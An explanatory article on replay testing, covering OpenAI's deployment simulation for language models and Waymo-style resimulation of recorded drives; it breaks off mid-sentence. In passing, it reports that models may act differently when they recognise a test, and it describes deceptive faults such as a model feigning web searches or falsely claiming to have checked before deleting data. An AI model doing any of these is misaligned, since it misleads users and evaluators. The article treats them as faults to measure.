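# Testing AI Models by Replaying Records of Real Use

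## What it means to test a model from a record

In replay testing, developers estimate how a new AI system will behave in use by running it on stored data from real use of an earlier system. The stored data is the record, which engineers also call a log or a trace. It may hold a drive by a car full of sensors, a conversation with a chat assistant, or a session in which an AI agent worked through a task. A replay is a new run of a system from such a record. Software engineers do an ordinary version of this in regression testing, when they send stored requests through a new release to see whether anything breaks. Makers of self-driving cars rerun recorded drives, and developers of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now rerun recorded conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes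 the version that the company has begun to use before releases, which it calls deployment simulation.

### Why tests written by hand fall short

Before a company releases a model, it wants to know how the model will behave with the people who use it. Most of the evidence comes from prompts that testers write, generate with another model, or pick because they are difficult. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why such prompts predict this behaviour poorly. They cover only the failures that testers thought of, and a new model may fail in other ways. When testers choose prompts because they are likely to cause failures, the failure rate on those prompts is a poor estimate of the rate among ordinary users. Models can also often recognise a test from signs such as an exam-style question or a request for a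 file named "solution.py", and they may behave differently if they infer that they are being tested. This last problem does not apply to every test. OpenAI notes that many of its older tests already come from production traffic, meaning real use of a released model.

Hand-written tests also tend to be short, often a single question, while some real use is long and messy. *PersonaForge* (2026), a project on simulating users, takes its figures from public collections of agent sessions and the internal logs of a deployed assistant. Of these sessions, 75.9% had two or more user messages, and the median was 10. Users corrected the assistant in 38.7% of the multi-message sessions, against 2.0% of the single-message ones, which leave little room for a correction. Users seldom gave the whole task at the start. They added to it, changed their minds and complained as the work went on.

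Ordinary chats tend to be shorter than agent sessions. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counted a mean of 7.5 exchanges and a median of 3 in ChatGPT conversations that people had chosen to share. In WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the mean was 3.3 and the median 2. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports a median of 8 turns in its newer dataset and argues that use is moving toward sustained work over many turns. That may be right, but one dataset gathered to study users' thoughts is weak evidence of a trend. It is safer to conclude that most chats are short, a minority run very long, and long histories are normal in agent work.

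A tester can imitate a short chat without much trouble, but long histories take much more work to invent, and even short ones come out unrealistic when a machine invents them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, compared 4,000 real conversations with 1,000 in which a user simulator (a language model that plays the user) talked to the same agents. The median length of the users' text was 19 words in the real conversations and 111 in the simulated ones. Real conversations had a median of three user turns, and about a quarter had just one, whereas simulated ones had a median of six, and a quarter reached the cap of eight. The study covers one simulator in one configuration, so others may do better. Still, it is hard to see how a developer could write thousands of believable twelve-turn histories by hand, with all their half-finished requests and misunderstandings.

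Replaying records lets developers test a model on conversations with real users, so they don't have to think up new cases as they would for a conventional test suite. Once they have built the replay pipeline, they can widen coverage by running more conversations. OpenAI keeps its hand-made and adversarial tests for rare and severe faults, since a sample of ordinary traffic will mostly miss them.

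### Why a conversation can be cut at any point

A language model generates text by continuing the text it is given. It carries no memory from one request to the next, so a chat application has to supply the whole conversation again each time the user sends a message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* both call this "stateless". Both companies now offer to store the history on their own servers, so that a programmer need only send the newest message. The model still processes the whole conversation at every turn, so OpenAI still bills the programmer for all the earlier text.

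The stored text of a conversation up to any point contains nearly everything that shaped the next reply. A tester can therefore cut the conversation after any user message, send the text before the cut to a different model, and see how that model would have replied. The second model need not have written any of the earlier replies. Anthropic, for example, tells programmers that the earlier assistant messages in a request don't have to come from Claude and that they can write these messages themselves.

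The source model is the released model that produced the recorded replies. The candidate model is the model under test, usually one that the developer has not yet released. The prefix is the part of the record that the tester keeps, up to the point where the candidate takes over. Resampling means generating a new reply to a recorded prefix. Chance plays a part in how a model generates text, so the same model may reply differently to the same prefix. One new reply shows one way the candidate can respond at that point, but a tester needs many replies to learn how often it responds that way.

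The prefix has to include text that the user never saw. Most applications put a system prompt and descriptions of the tools the model can use before the conversation. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions and may also give the current time. If a tester leaves out any of this text or swaps in a newer version, the candidate answers in a different situation from the recorded one. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write that a model's behaviour is always conditional on the context that elicits it.

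A model's reasoning does not pass cleanly to another model. Recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, and users see little or none of it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how the company binds this reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a programmer changes an earlier message, Anthropic's servers reject the request or drop the reasoning that came after the change. If the conversation moves to a model that cannot read the old reasoning, the servers always drop it, so the new model gets what the old one wrote and did without the reasons. These rules apply to customers who use Claude through Anthropic's interface, and may not apply to a company that replays its own records internally. But anyone who runs a replay has to decide what to do about the original model's reasoning.

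### A spreadsheet, twelve turns and a new model at turn 7

Suppose a choir's treasurer keeps the members' fees in a spreadsheet and asks an assistant that can edit the file to help her organize it. The conversation lasts 12 turns, where a turn is one message from her and the assistant's reply. The company behind the assistant later has a candidate model take over the recorded conversation at turn 7.

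| Part of the record | What happened | In the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Turns 1 to 6, both sides | The assistant adds up fees by month. She corrects it twice, and in turn 4 she mentions that the choir has two members named Anna Berg. | Fixed |
| Turn 7, her message | She asks the assistant to get rid of the duplicate rows. | Fixed |
| Turn 7, the reply | The source model deletes three rows, one of which belonged to the second Anna Berg. | New: the candidate model writes its own reply |
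| Turns 8 to 12 | She complains, the source model restores the row, and they finish the totals. | Set aside |

The first two rows of the table are the prefix. The tester grades the candidate's reply in turn 7. The candidate might delete the second Anna Berg as well, ask about her first, or delete her and claim to have checked. To write this test by hand, someone would have had to think of giving two people the same name, mention it in passing three turns before it mattered, and fill the surrounding turns with plausible bookkeeping.

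The prefix also contains six replies that the candidate did not write, so a replay at turn 7 shows how the candidate handles a conversation that another model helped to shape. A better model might have got the monthly totals right the first time. The treasurer would then not have had to correct them, and the conversation might have reached turn 7 in a different state or not at all.

The example raises two questions. The first is whether the treasurer, who was tidying a spreadsheet, agreed to let the company use her messages as test material. OpenAI replays ChatGPT conversations only from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and it removes identifying information first. The people who contributed to WildChat explicitly consented to the release of their conversations. Neither arrangement requires consent from people like the choir members, whose names and unpaid fees are in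 the spreadsheet.

The second question is what she would have said next. In the record, her eighth message is a complaint about a missing row. If the candidate asks her which Anna Berg she means, that complaint no longer makes sense, and nobody knows what she would have written instead. OpenAI's procedure avoids the problem by stopping after the one new reply, but any test that continues the conversation has to solve it.

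### What an agent session adds

The assistant in the example is a small agent, a model that acts through tools as well as writing replies. To read the spreadsheet, it generates a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and the cells. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation as text, and the model continues from there. The record of an agent session therefore contains tool calls and their results alongside the messages. Up to the cut, a replay works as it does for chat, because the candidate receives the old results with the rest of the prefix.

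Testing gets harder after the cut. Suppose the candidate searches the sheet for every row with the name Berg before it deletes anything. The source model never ran that search, so the record has no result for it. To get one, the tester needs the file as it stood after turn 6, because the treasurer's current copy includes the changes from turns 7 to 12. Emails are harder to handle than files. If the treasurer had asked the assistant to email everyone who still owed money, a careless replay would send those emails again.

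According to Williams and colleagues, a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on or change things outside the conversation. Rebuilding those things exactly may be impossible in practice. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems is worse, because the model could do the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Not every agent session is that long. Anthropic reports that the median turn in Claude Code, its programming agent, lasts about 45 seconds, though the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. It warns that tests meant for models with shorter runs may miss such failures. When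 OpenAI later replayed some of these sessions with new safeguards, it cautioned that a rerun would not always produce the same misbehaviour, partly because of chance and partly because it could not rebuild the environment perfectly.

### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop replay, the system's new outputs do not affect what happens next. Chess players train this way when they cover the moves of a printed game, decide what they would play, uncover the real move, and go on to the next printed position whatever they decided. In a closed-loop replay, which engineers also call resimulation, the new outputs do affect what happens next. This is like setting up the position from move 20 of the printed game and playing on against a friend. The friend responds to the player's moves, so by move 25 the game may look nothing like the printed one.

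Replay testing takes the terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" from work on self-driving cars. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents a public test for planners, the parts of the driving software that choose the car's path. In the open-loop mode, the car follows the path it took on the real drive, whatever the planner proposes, and the planner scores well if its proposals stay close to what the human driver did. In the closed-loop mode, the car goes where the planner sends it, and the score depends on factors such as collisions, progress along the route and obedience to the speed limit.

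In an open-loop replay of the treasurer's conversation, the tester would collect the candidate's reply at turn 7, replace it with the source model's reply, then collect the candidate's reply at turn 8, and so on to the end. Every reply answers something she really wrote, but the tester never finds out what the candidate's own choices would have led to. OpenAI's single new reply is the smallest case of open-loop replay. In a closed-loop replay, the candidate's reply stays in the conversation, the spreadsheet changes accordingly, and a person or, more often, a user simulator plays the treasurer from turn 8 on. The tester can then see the consequences of the candidate's choices, but those consequences depend partly on what the simulator makes up.

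A shortcut between the two is to keep the candidate's reply and carry on with her recorded messages. The candidate asks which Anna Berg she means, but her next recorded message is an angry one about a row that is still there. This gap between the replay and the record is called divergence, and it also occurs when driving records are replayed. If the planner brakes where the human driver kept going, the car behind does not react, because it is repeating a path recorded when nobody braked. Karnchanachari and colleagues found that such runs quickly drift away from the record. They gave the surrounding cars a simple driving rule so that they could respond, which reduced the number of false collisions.

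## How recorded drives are rerun in simulation

The main difficulty in replaying drives is that the car behind cannot react to what the software does. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, faced this problem when it studied its safety drivers, trained employees who sit behind the wheel during tests and take over when the software seems about to do something dangerous. When a safety driver brakes, that may prevent a crash, but the company can't tell from the record alone whether the software would have braked in time.

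### Rerunning the seconds after a takeover

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how Waymo fills this gap with "what if" simulation. Engineers give the driving software the car's recorded position, orientation, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and let it drive on in simulation for a few seconds. This estimates the path the car would have taken if the safety driver had not taken over. Everything before the takeover really happened, so the starting situation is more realistic than an invented one.

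The engineers then compare the simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone else on the road. If the simulated car never occupies the same space as a recorded car, cyclist or pedestrian, they count no contact. If the paths overlap, there may have been a collision, but it isn't certain.

Schwall and colleagues explain why with a hypothetical case. A pedestrian is on the pavement near a crossing, and the software begins to slow the car. The safety driver judges that the pedestrian isn't trying to cross, takes over, and brings the car back to its earlier speed. The driver behind has no reason to brake and doesn't. In the rerun, the software slows the car a good deal before driving on, but the recorded car behind keeps its original speed and runs into the back of it. A real driver behind would probably have slowed down too.

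The engineers replace the other road user's recorded motion only when paths overlap like this. They discard the part after the takeover and generate a new path with a model of how people avoid collisions. In the example, the simulated driver behind responds to the slowing car by braking or swerving after a reaction time, within the limits of what people and vehicles can do. The reaction begins when events depart from what the driver expected. Waymo has different models for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and for different triggers, such as a car braking ahead or someone emerging from behind an obstruction. It calibrated them on data from real collisions and near-collisions.

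If the paths still overlap after this second simulation, Waymo counts a simulated contact. It grades the contact by what the car hit, how fast and at what angle. The grades come from ISO 26262, an international safety standard for road vehicles, and run from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (critical injuries possible).

Engineers can also run a newer version of the software from the same moment, and Waymo keeps its takeovers in a library of scenes for that purpose. For its published figures, Waymo used the version that was driving the car at the time. Schwall and colleagues thought results from the newer software could be misleading, because engineers had improved it using what they learned from those takeovers.

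### What 6.1 million miles of takeovers showed

Waymo applied the method to 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with safety drivers. It added the contacts from 65,000 miles driven there without safety drivers, up to September 2020. This gave 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated, including trivial events such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. None reached S2 or S3, the two highest severity classes. Eight contacts, five of them simulated, set off an airbag in one of the vehicles or would have.

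| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 14 | 2 |
| Vehicles crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hits the stationary car | 1 | 2 |

Without the simulations, Waymo's main problem would seem to be other drivers rear-ending its cars. The simulations add 14 crossing and turning collisions from encounters that ended without contact on the road. The simulated and real collisions probably differ because a safety driver can brake for a truck that ignores a stop sign but can do little about an inattentive driver behind. In one simulated collision with such a truck, the software began to brake hard before the truck entered the car's lane, but the car still hit it after slowing from 44 to 31 miles per hour.

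More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Schwall and colleagues note that only a tiny fraction of takeovers have anything to do with safety, so this percentage would be high even if the software handled dangerous moments poorly. The 29 simulated contacts are more informative, but each depends on an assumption about how another person would have behaved.

In the head-on case, another vehicle came toward the Waymo car in the wrong lane late at night. In the simulation, the software brought the car to a complete stop, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 miles per hour. The engineers kept that vehicle on its recorded path because they judged its driver to be badly impaired or tired. If they had assumed an alert driver, the collision might not have been counted.

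Reruns can also miss crashes, because the collision-avoidance models give one response to each situation, whereas real drivers differ in reaction time and sometimes look away at the wrong moment. Schwall and colleagues suggest estimating a range of outcomes with probabilities instead, though this would make the method more complex. They also say that 6.1 million miles is too few to measure how often severe crashes happen. Because Waymo's models of human behaviour are proprietary, outsiders can't rerun the simulations behind the published results.

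### Changing a recorded drive on purpose

Engineers can also alter a recorded drive to see what might have happened under different conditions. Applied Intuition's *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* (2021) explains how. The company sells a tool for this, so its page is both a description of common practice and an advertisement.

The tool first runs the perception software, which detects objects, in open loop on the recorded sensor data. It then gives the detected objects to the planner and runs the planner in closed loop. The record may give each object's position relative to the recorded car, so the tool has to correct these positions as the simulated car's position diverges from the recorded car's. For instance, a truck that was 20 metres ahead of the recorded car is 15 metres ahead of a simulated car that has driven 5 metres further.

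Before a rerun, an engineer can change several things:

- **Road users.** The engineer adds a pedestrian, removes a car, or makes one go faster. The tool can also swap a recorded car for an artificial one that follows a path the engineer has drawn.
- **Surroundings.** The same drive can take place in rain or at another time of day.
- **Faults.** A sensor restarts or gives faulty readings, or part of the driving system goes offline for a while.
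- **Noise.** The engineer adds random errors to the sensor data, for example to the lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

By changing a single recorded drive, an engineer can create many tests, including combinations of conditions that the test cars may never meet on the road. But the more the engineer changes, the less they can tell from the record how the other road users would have behaved.

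Engineers need to know that the simulation is accurate before they trust any of these reruns. Applied Intuition recommends rerunning stretches where the safety driver did not take over and confirming that the simulated drive stays close to the recorded one. If the simulated car drifts from its recorded path although nothing has changed, the simulation is probably at fault. One cause is slow hardware. Driving software running on a rented server weaker than the car's computer can fall behind the simulation and brake late, and the delay can vary between runs.

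Engineers can also measure divergence, most simply as the distance between the simulated car and the recorded car at the same moment. Gulino, Fu and colleagues call this distance log divergence in their paper on *Waymax*, a free simulator built around Waymo's public driving data. Other measures compare heading, speed and acceleration. *Using Divergence to Conduct Log-Based Simulations*, a patent application that the European Patent Office published in 2021, describes a time limit based on such a comparison. A first simulation finds the point where the simulated car departs from the recorded one and starts a timer there. The software passes if a particular type of event does not occur before the timer runs out. A second simulation uses the same point to decide when the software should take control. A time limit makes sense because a recorded scene becomes less reliable the longer the car has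 been off its recorded path.

### Recorded, rule-based and learned road users

Once the simulated car behaves differently from the recorded one, testers must choose how the other road users move. The simplest choice is playback, where they repeat their recorded motion. These road users are called non-reactive because the simulated car's actions don't affect them. Reactive road users respond to the car, using either a fixed rule or a model trained on recorded traffic.

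Playback can produce absurd scenes, such as one in a demonstration by Gulino and colleagues where recorded cars drive straight through the tested vehicle after it has stopped. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that playback makes other drivers look far more aggressive than they are because they never give way, which counts unfairly against the planner.

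Playback can also make a planner look better than it is. If a car has to merge into a busy lane and the record has a gap opening after four seconds, the gap will open whatever the car does. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, warn that software trained in such a simulation may learn to wait for the guaranteed gap instead of negotiating for space. They trained their own software among a mixture of reactive and replayed road users, which worked better than either kind alone. Compared with software trained only in open loop, it had up to 27.0% fewer collisions on one public dataset and 79.5% fewer at crowded intersections in another.

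Yet Yadav and Meisen used plain playback to test it. They argue that with reactive road users, a tester couldn't tell whether a good or bad result came from the software or from the model that moves the traffic. Playback treats every planner the same way, so other researchers can reproduce the result. That is a reasonable defence of using playback to compare planners, but it does not make the collision counts realistic.

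Many simulators use a rule called the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's speed according to the vehicle in front. In *Waymax*, each car keeps to its recorded path and adjusts only its speed. Karnchanachari and colleagues used the same rule in their planner test, nuPlan, but made the cars follow the centre of their lane. Even in nuPlan's reactive mode, they kept pedestrians and cyclists on their recorded paths regardless of what the car does, because pedestrians and cyclists often don't cooperate with traffic and are hard to model.

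Montali and colleagues call rule-based drivers too accommodating, while *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) finds them uncooperative at junctions. Both can be right, because the rule responds only to the vehicle ahead. A rule-based car will brake for a slow car in its lane but drive across the path of one coming from the side.

Peng and colleagues replaced the rule-based cars in nuPlan with a model trained to produce traffic like that on real roads. To save computation, they applied it only to the road users most likely to interact with the tested car, judged by distance, relative speed and direction, and left the rest on their recorded paths. They then scored the same planners in both kinds of traffic, with 100 as a perfect score. They also scored the human driver's recorded drive by having the tested car repeat it.

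| What drives the tested car | Ordinary scenes, rule-based cars | Ordinary scenes, learned cars | Hard scenes, rule-based cars | Hard scenes, learned cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 91.29 | 90.48 | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |
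| PlanTF (learned) | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the rule-based cars. The human driver had driven through these scenes in real traffic, so the score of 75.86 reflects the simulated cars' behavior more than the driver's. In the hard scenes, the two planners that rely on rules lead when the simulated cars are rule-based but fall behind both learned planners when the cars are learned. In the ordinary scenes, they still lead with learned cars, but by a smaller margin.

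Peng and colleagues conclude that their version is fairer. Their traffic resembles the records more closely. For example, 4.79% of their simulated vehicles leave the drivable area, against 4.36% in the records and none of the rule-based cars. But learned planners and learned traffic both imitate recorded human driving, so the learned planners may also gain from meeting cars that behave like those in their training data. The table clearly shows that the choice of traffic can change which planner wins.

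### Scoring traffic against a single recorded future

If the traffic matters this much, developers need a way to test it. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that began in 2023, measures how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic. Entrants receive one second of a recorded scene and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, with up to 128 road users. Counting collisions would be a poor way to score the simulations, because cars that never move would get a perfect score and real traffic includes distracted drivers, who sometimes crash.

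Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the competition's 2025 page, points out that the record holds only one of the many ways real traffic could have developed from the same starting point. The organizers therefore use the 32 simulated futures to estimate how probable the recorded one is. For a car's speed at a given moment, they sort the 32 simulated speeds into a histogram and find the share that falls in the same bin as the recorded speed. In 2023 they did this for nine measures, including acceleration, distance to the nearest object and distance to the edge of the road, and took a weighted average in which collisions and leaving the road counted double.

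The best 2023 entry scored 0.517. Road users that kept their speed and direction scored 0.238. Copying the real recorded future 32 times scored 0.765, which Montali and colleagues treat as the practical upper limit. They warn that some entries worked partly by discarding simulated futures that contained collisions. If a poor planner had caused some of those collisions, discarding them would make that planner look safer than it is.

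The competition requires entrants to keep the tested car separate from the other road users, so that a developer could later swap in other driving software. But in the 2023 contest the entrants simulated the tested car as well, and nobody tested the simulated traffic with outside software. Montali and colleagues named this as a task for later contests.

### ReactSim-Bench and the car that leaves its path

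*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, June 2026) tests the missing case by moving the tested car along a path that differs from the recorded one and checking whether the simulated road users cope.

The suitable paths come from recorded nuPlan scenes where cars were close enough to affect each other. A planner ran 16 times in each scene to produce varied paths. Paths were discarded if they stayed too close to the record, left the road, broke physical limits or barely affected anyone, and the rest were checked by hand. Only conflicts that the other drivers could avoid by driving sensibly were kept. This left 2,636 scenarios, each with one second of recorded history and eight seconds of simulation. In 937 of them the car keeps roughly to its recorded route but speeds up, slows down or stops. In 900 it shifts sideways, for example into another lane, and in 799 it goes in a different direction.

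Zhang and colleagues tested plain playback on scenarios they chose because they force the other drivers to react. At least one road user collided with the tested car in 83.46% of the scenarios. In 98.14%, the time to collision (the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing) fell below half a second. Because of how the scenarios were chosen, these rates can't be assumed to hold for ordinary reruns.

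They then ran six learned traffic models on the same scenarios. For this comparison they counted the road users at fault in collisions with the tested car and averaged the count over all scenarios. Stationary vehicles and vehicles that the tested car hits from behind are not normally at fault. The measure therefore differs from the 83.46%, which includes every collision.

| How the other road users move | At-fault collisions per scenario, tested car leaves its path | At-fault collisions per scenario, model drives every vehicle | Average distance from recorded paths (metres) | Steps with impossible acceleration |
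|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain playback | 0.98 | not applicable | not applicable | 0.16% |
| CTG | 0.62 | 0.253 | 1.94 | 10.87% |
| VBD | 0.23 | 0.082 | 1.16 | 0.01% |
| MTR | 0.15 | 0.078 | 2.55 | 0.64% |
| SMART | 0.14 | 0.013 | 0.80 | 9.74% |
| CATK | 0.14 | 0.010 | 0.80 | 10.25% |
| TrajTok | 0.14 | 0.010 | 0.83 | 3.23% |

All six models cause fewer collisions than playback, and the best four cut them by about 85%. Those four still cause an at-fault collision in about one of every seven scenarios, even though Zhang and colleagues picked scenarios where the other drivers could avoid a collision.

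A model can fit the record closely and still react badly when the tested car leaves its path. The middle columns cover runs in which each model drove every vehicle, including the tested car, and was scored on how close it stayed to what really happened. SMART, CATK and TrajTok did this very well, with almost no collisions, but their collisions rose between 11 and 15 times when the tested car left its path. MTR followed the recorded paths least closely of all six models, yet it avoided the tested car about as well as the best models and far better than CTG. CATK is a version of SMART with extra training, which improved its fit to the record but made its reactions slightly worse.

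Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why simulated vehicles can respond poorly when the tested car departs from the record. Each record contains only one course of events, so a model that learns to reproduce records gets little training in responding to a car that does something else. And when the model drives every vehicle, it can arrange the others around the path it has predicted for the tested car. In a real test the model doesn't control that car, so the prediction can be wrong. In one scenario, a car on a ramp joins the main road earlier than in the record. Under CTG, the car behind stays close to its recorded path and hits the merging car. CATK slows the car behind, but too little. Only TrajTok slows it enough to avoid the collision.

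The models had to update their plans twice a second in these runs. Updating more often generally led to better reactions because the model had newer information about the tested car. But small prediction errors can build up with each update, so the most frequent updating wasn't best for every model.

Models with fewer collisions don't always drive realistically, as the last column shows. SMART and CATK exceed the limit for physically plausible acceleration, 6 metres per second squared, in about a tenth of all steps. If a simulated car avoids a crash by braking harder than real brakes allow, the tested planner looks better than it is. The benchmark also tests only how other cars respond to the tested car, which follows its new path to the end without responding to them.

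### Driving off the recorded route

So far the simulated road has mostly been a map with moving boxes on it. Driving software that works from camera images also needs images from the simulated car's position, where the recorded car took none. Engineers therefore build a three-dimensional copy of the scene from the recorded images and draw new views from it. This works well near the recorded route. Further away, the simulated car may face a side of a vehicle that the cameras never captured, and the new views become badly distorted.

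Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, measured how the reconstruction of another car affects a test. Their method generates a complete model of a vehicle from one recorded image, including the sides that the image doesn't show. They tested a planner that works from camera images in nine scenes from Waymo's data. In each scene, one other car cut in, approached from the front, or stood still facing the tested car. The planner avoided a collision in 12 of 54 runs (22.2%) with the ordinary reconstruction of that car, and in 34 of 54 (63.0%) with the generated model. The planner was the same in both cases and the other car was set to make the same moves, so the difference came from how the simulator drew that car. A company that relied on the first figure could spend months trying to fix the planner when the failures came mainly from the simulator.

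In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates the whole scene, including camera images and matching lidar data, as the simulated car moves. It is adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that produces interactive three-dimensional environments. In one demonstration, a simulation begins with a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way, then switches to generated images as the Waymo car evades it. Engineers can send the car along a completely new route, rearrange the road and its traffic lights, or ask in plain words for fog or a different time of day. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with the sensor data a Waymo car would have collected.

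A "what if" rerun that uses a reconstruction has to stay near the recorded route, because the picture breaks down when the car strays too far. Waymo says its model stays realistic and consistent farther from the route, and suggests using it to check whether a car that yielded could safely have gone ahead. The company also generates scenes that no Waymo car has recorded, such as an encounter with a tornado or an elephant.

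On the new route, however, the record no longer constrains what the car meets. The model generates the buildings, the parked cars and the appearance of any pedestrian who steps off the kerb from its training data. Waymo's announcement offers video clips as evidence of realism but no measurements of how often a drive through a generated street ends the same way as one through the real street. Waymo also says that longer simulations are harder to keep stable. The difference that one vehicle made in the tests by Zhao and colleagues is a good reason to want those measurements before treating a crash or a safe drive on a generated street as evidence about the car.

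## How a recorded conversation becomes a test

Waymo's generated streets take a simulated car a long way from its recorded route. OpenAI's deployment simulation stays much closer to its records, because it stops after one new reply. Williams and colleagues set the method out in five steps:

1. From recent conversations with the released model, pick user messages at random, giving every eligible message the same chance. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and remove the rest.
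2. Have the candidate write the next reply to each of these prefixes, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list of known faults.
4. Add any new fault of interest to the list, fix the procedure for detecting each fault, and count how often each one occurs. The resulting rates are the forecast.
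5. After release, run the same procedure on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Step 1 draws individual messages, so a long conversation is more likely to be sampled than a short one. The treasurer's conversation could be sampled at any of its 12 turns, while a single question about the weather has only one. The forecast therefore describes the average reply and doesn't measure how many users will encounter a fault.

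In step 4, another language model, called a grader, follows written instructions for detecting one fault and labels only the last reply. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader for a list of 20 faults. Eleven concern harmful content or the treatment of vulnerable users, such as helping with a violent crime or encouraging a delusion. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

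If the candidate deletes the second Anna Berg and falsely claims to have checked first, the grader for lying about tools should catch it. If the candidate asks about her instead, the grader for needless requests for confirmation has to decide whether the question was needless, since the treasurer said in turn 4 that two members share the name. People could reasonably disagree, and the forecast depends on whether the grader's instructions favor counting such a question as needless.

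The researchers freeze those instructions before they look at real conversations with the new model. Otherwise they could adjust the graders until the forecast matched the outcome. Freezing also makes some grading mistakes less harmful. A grader that misses a third of all cases lowers the forecast and the real rate by about the same factor, so the two can still be compared, although neither gives the true frequency.

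In step 5, OpenAI checks whether the list missed an important fault, whether the rate of each known fault rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the actual ones. For GPT-5.4, it used conversations from the second and third weeks after release.

### Reading r_c(X → Y)

Williams and colleagues write the forecast as r_c(X → Y), where X is the new model that writes the replies, Y is the old model whose conversations supply the prefixes, and c is the fault. They write r_c(X) for the rate at which X commits the fault in real use.

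For example, when GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply in conversations that people had with GPT-5.2, about 25 of every 100,000 replies contained hateful content. This gave a forecast of r_hate(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2) = 25.1 per 100,000. After release, the actual rate, r_hate(GPT-5.4), was 39.0 per 100,000, about 1.6 times the forecast.

The rate is roughly the number of faulty replies, K, divided by the number of replies, N. A rare fault may not turn up at all, and the multiplicative error of a zero forecast is undefined. The researchers therefore use (K + ½) / (N + 1). If a fault never appears in 200,000 replies, this gives a rate of 0.25 per 100,000 instead of zero. If it appears 20 times, the rate is 10.25 per 100,000 instead of 10, so the correction matters only for the rarest faults.

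### What the record has to contain

The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the replay matches the product, and the messages on the user's screen are only part of what the source model received. The table, whose details are invented, shows what could go wrong in the treasurer's conversation if the tester lacked one of the other parts.

| Part of the record | What happens in the replay without it |
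|---|---|
| System prompt | The real one tells the assistant to ask before deleting anything. The candidate never sees that instruction, deletes the rows at once, and gets a fault that users would not have met. |
| Tool results as the tools returned them | The tester reads the spreadsheet again today. The duplicate rows are already gone, so her request in turn 7 makes no sense. |
| Retrieved documents | In turn 2 the source model looked up the choir's fee rules on a web page, which has changed since. The earlier replies now contradict their own source. |
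| Saved memory | A note from an earlier conversation records that she wants rows hidden, never deleted. The candidate has no reason to hold back. |
| Hidden reasoning | The source model worked out in turn 3 that an unlabelled column holds late fees, but never told her. The candidate has to work it out again or guess. |
| Settings | The tester lets the candidate reason for longer than the product does. It notices the second Anna Berg more often than it will for real users. |

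There is good evidence that the system prompt matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testing report published with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes some steps backward in how the model handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with them by updating the system prompt of its chat application, and left training changes for future models. A replay with the old prompt would have predicted a problem that most users of the chat application no longer encounter.

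Testers sometimes leave the system prompt out on purpose. In a post on protecting users' well-being, Anthropic says it does this in its tests on suicide and self-harm to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. This is a sensible way to compare two models, but the results can't predict how often a behavior will occur in the product.

Wrong settings are harder to notice, because the replies look normal. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations through different software from the one that serves ChatGPT's users. They suspect that this mismatch, which they have since corrected, caused most of the error that came from the replay itself. Their largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common in use as they had predicted. They also left out conversations with attached files, which their software could not process, so their ChatGPT sample would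 have excluded a conversation like the treasurer's.

### Replaying a model on its own conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model than they brought to the old one. Testers can separate these causes by replaying a model on its own conversations. When GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from its own traffic, the conversations are ones people brought to that model. Apart from chance, any gap between r_c(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4) and r_c(GPT-5.4) must then come from the replay.

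The researchers then change only the prefixes. They compare r_c(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2) with r_c(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4), which share the same model and software, so the remaining gap comes from the conversations. The two ratios multiply to give the whole error:

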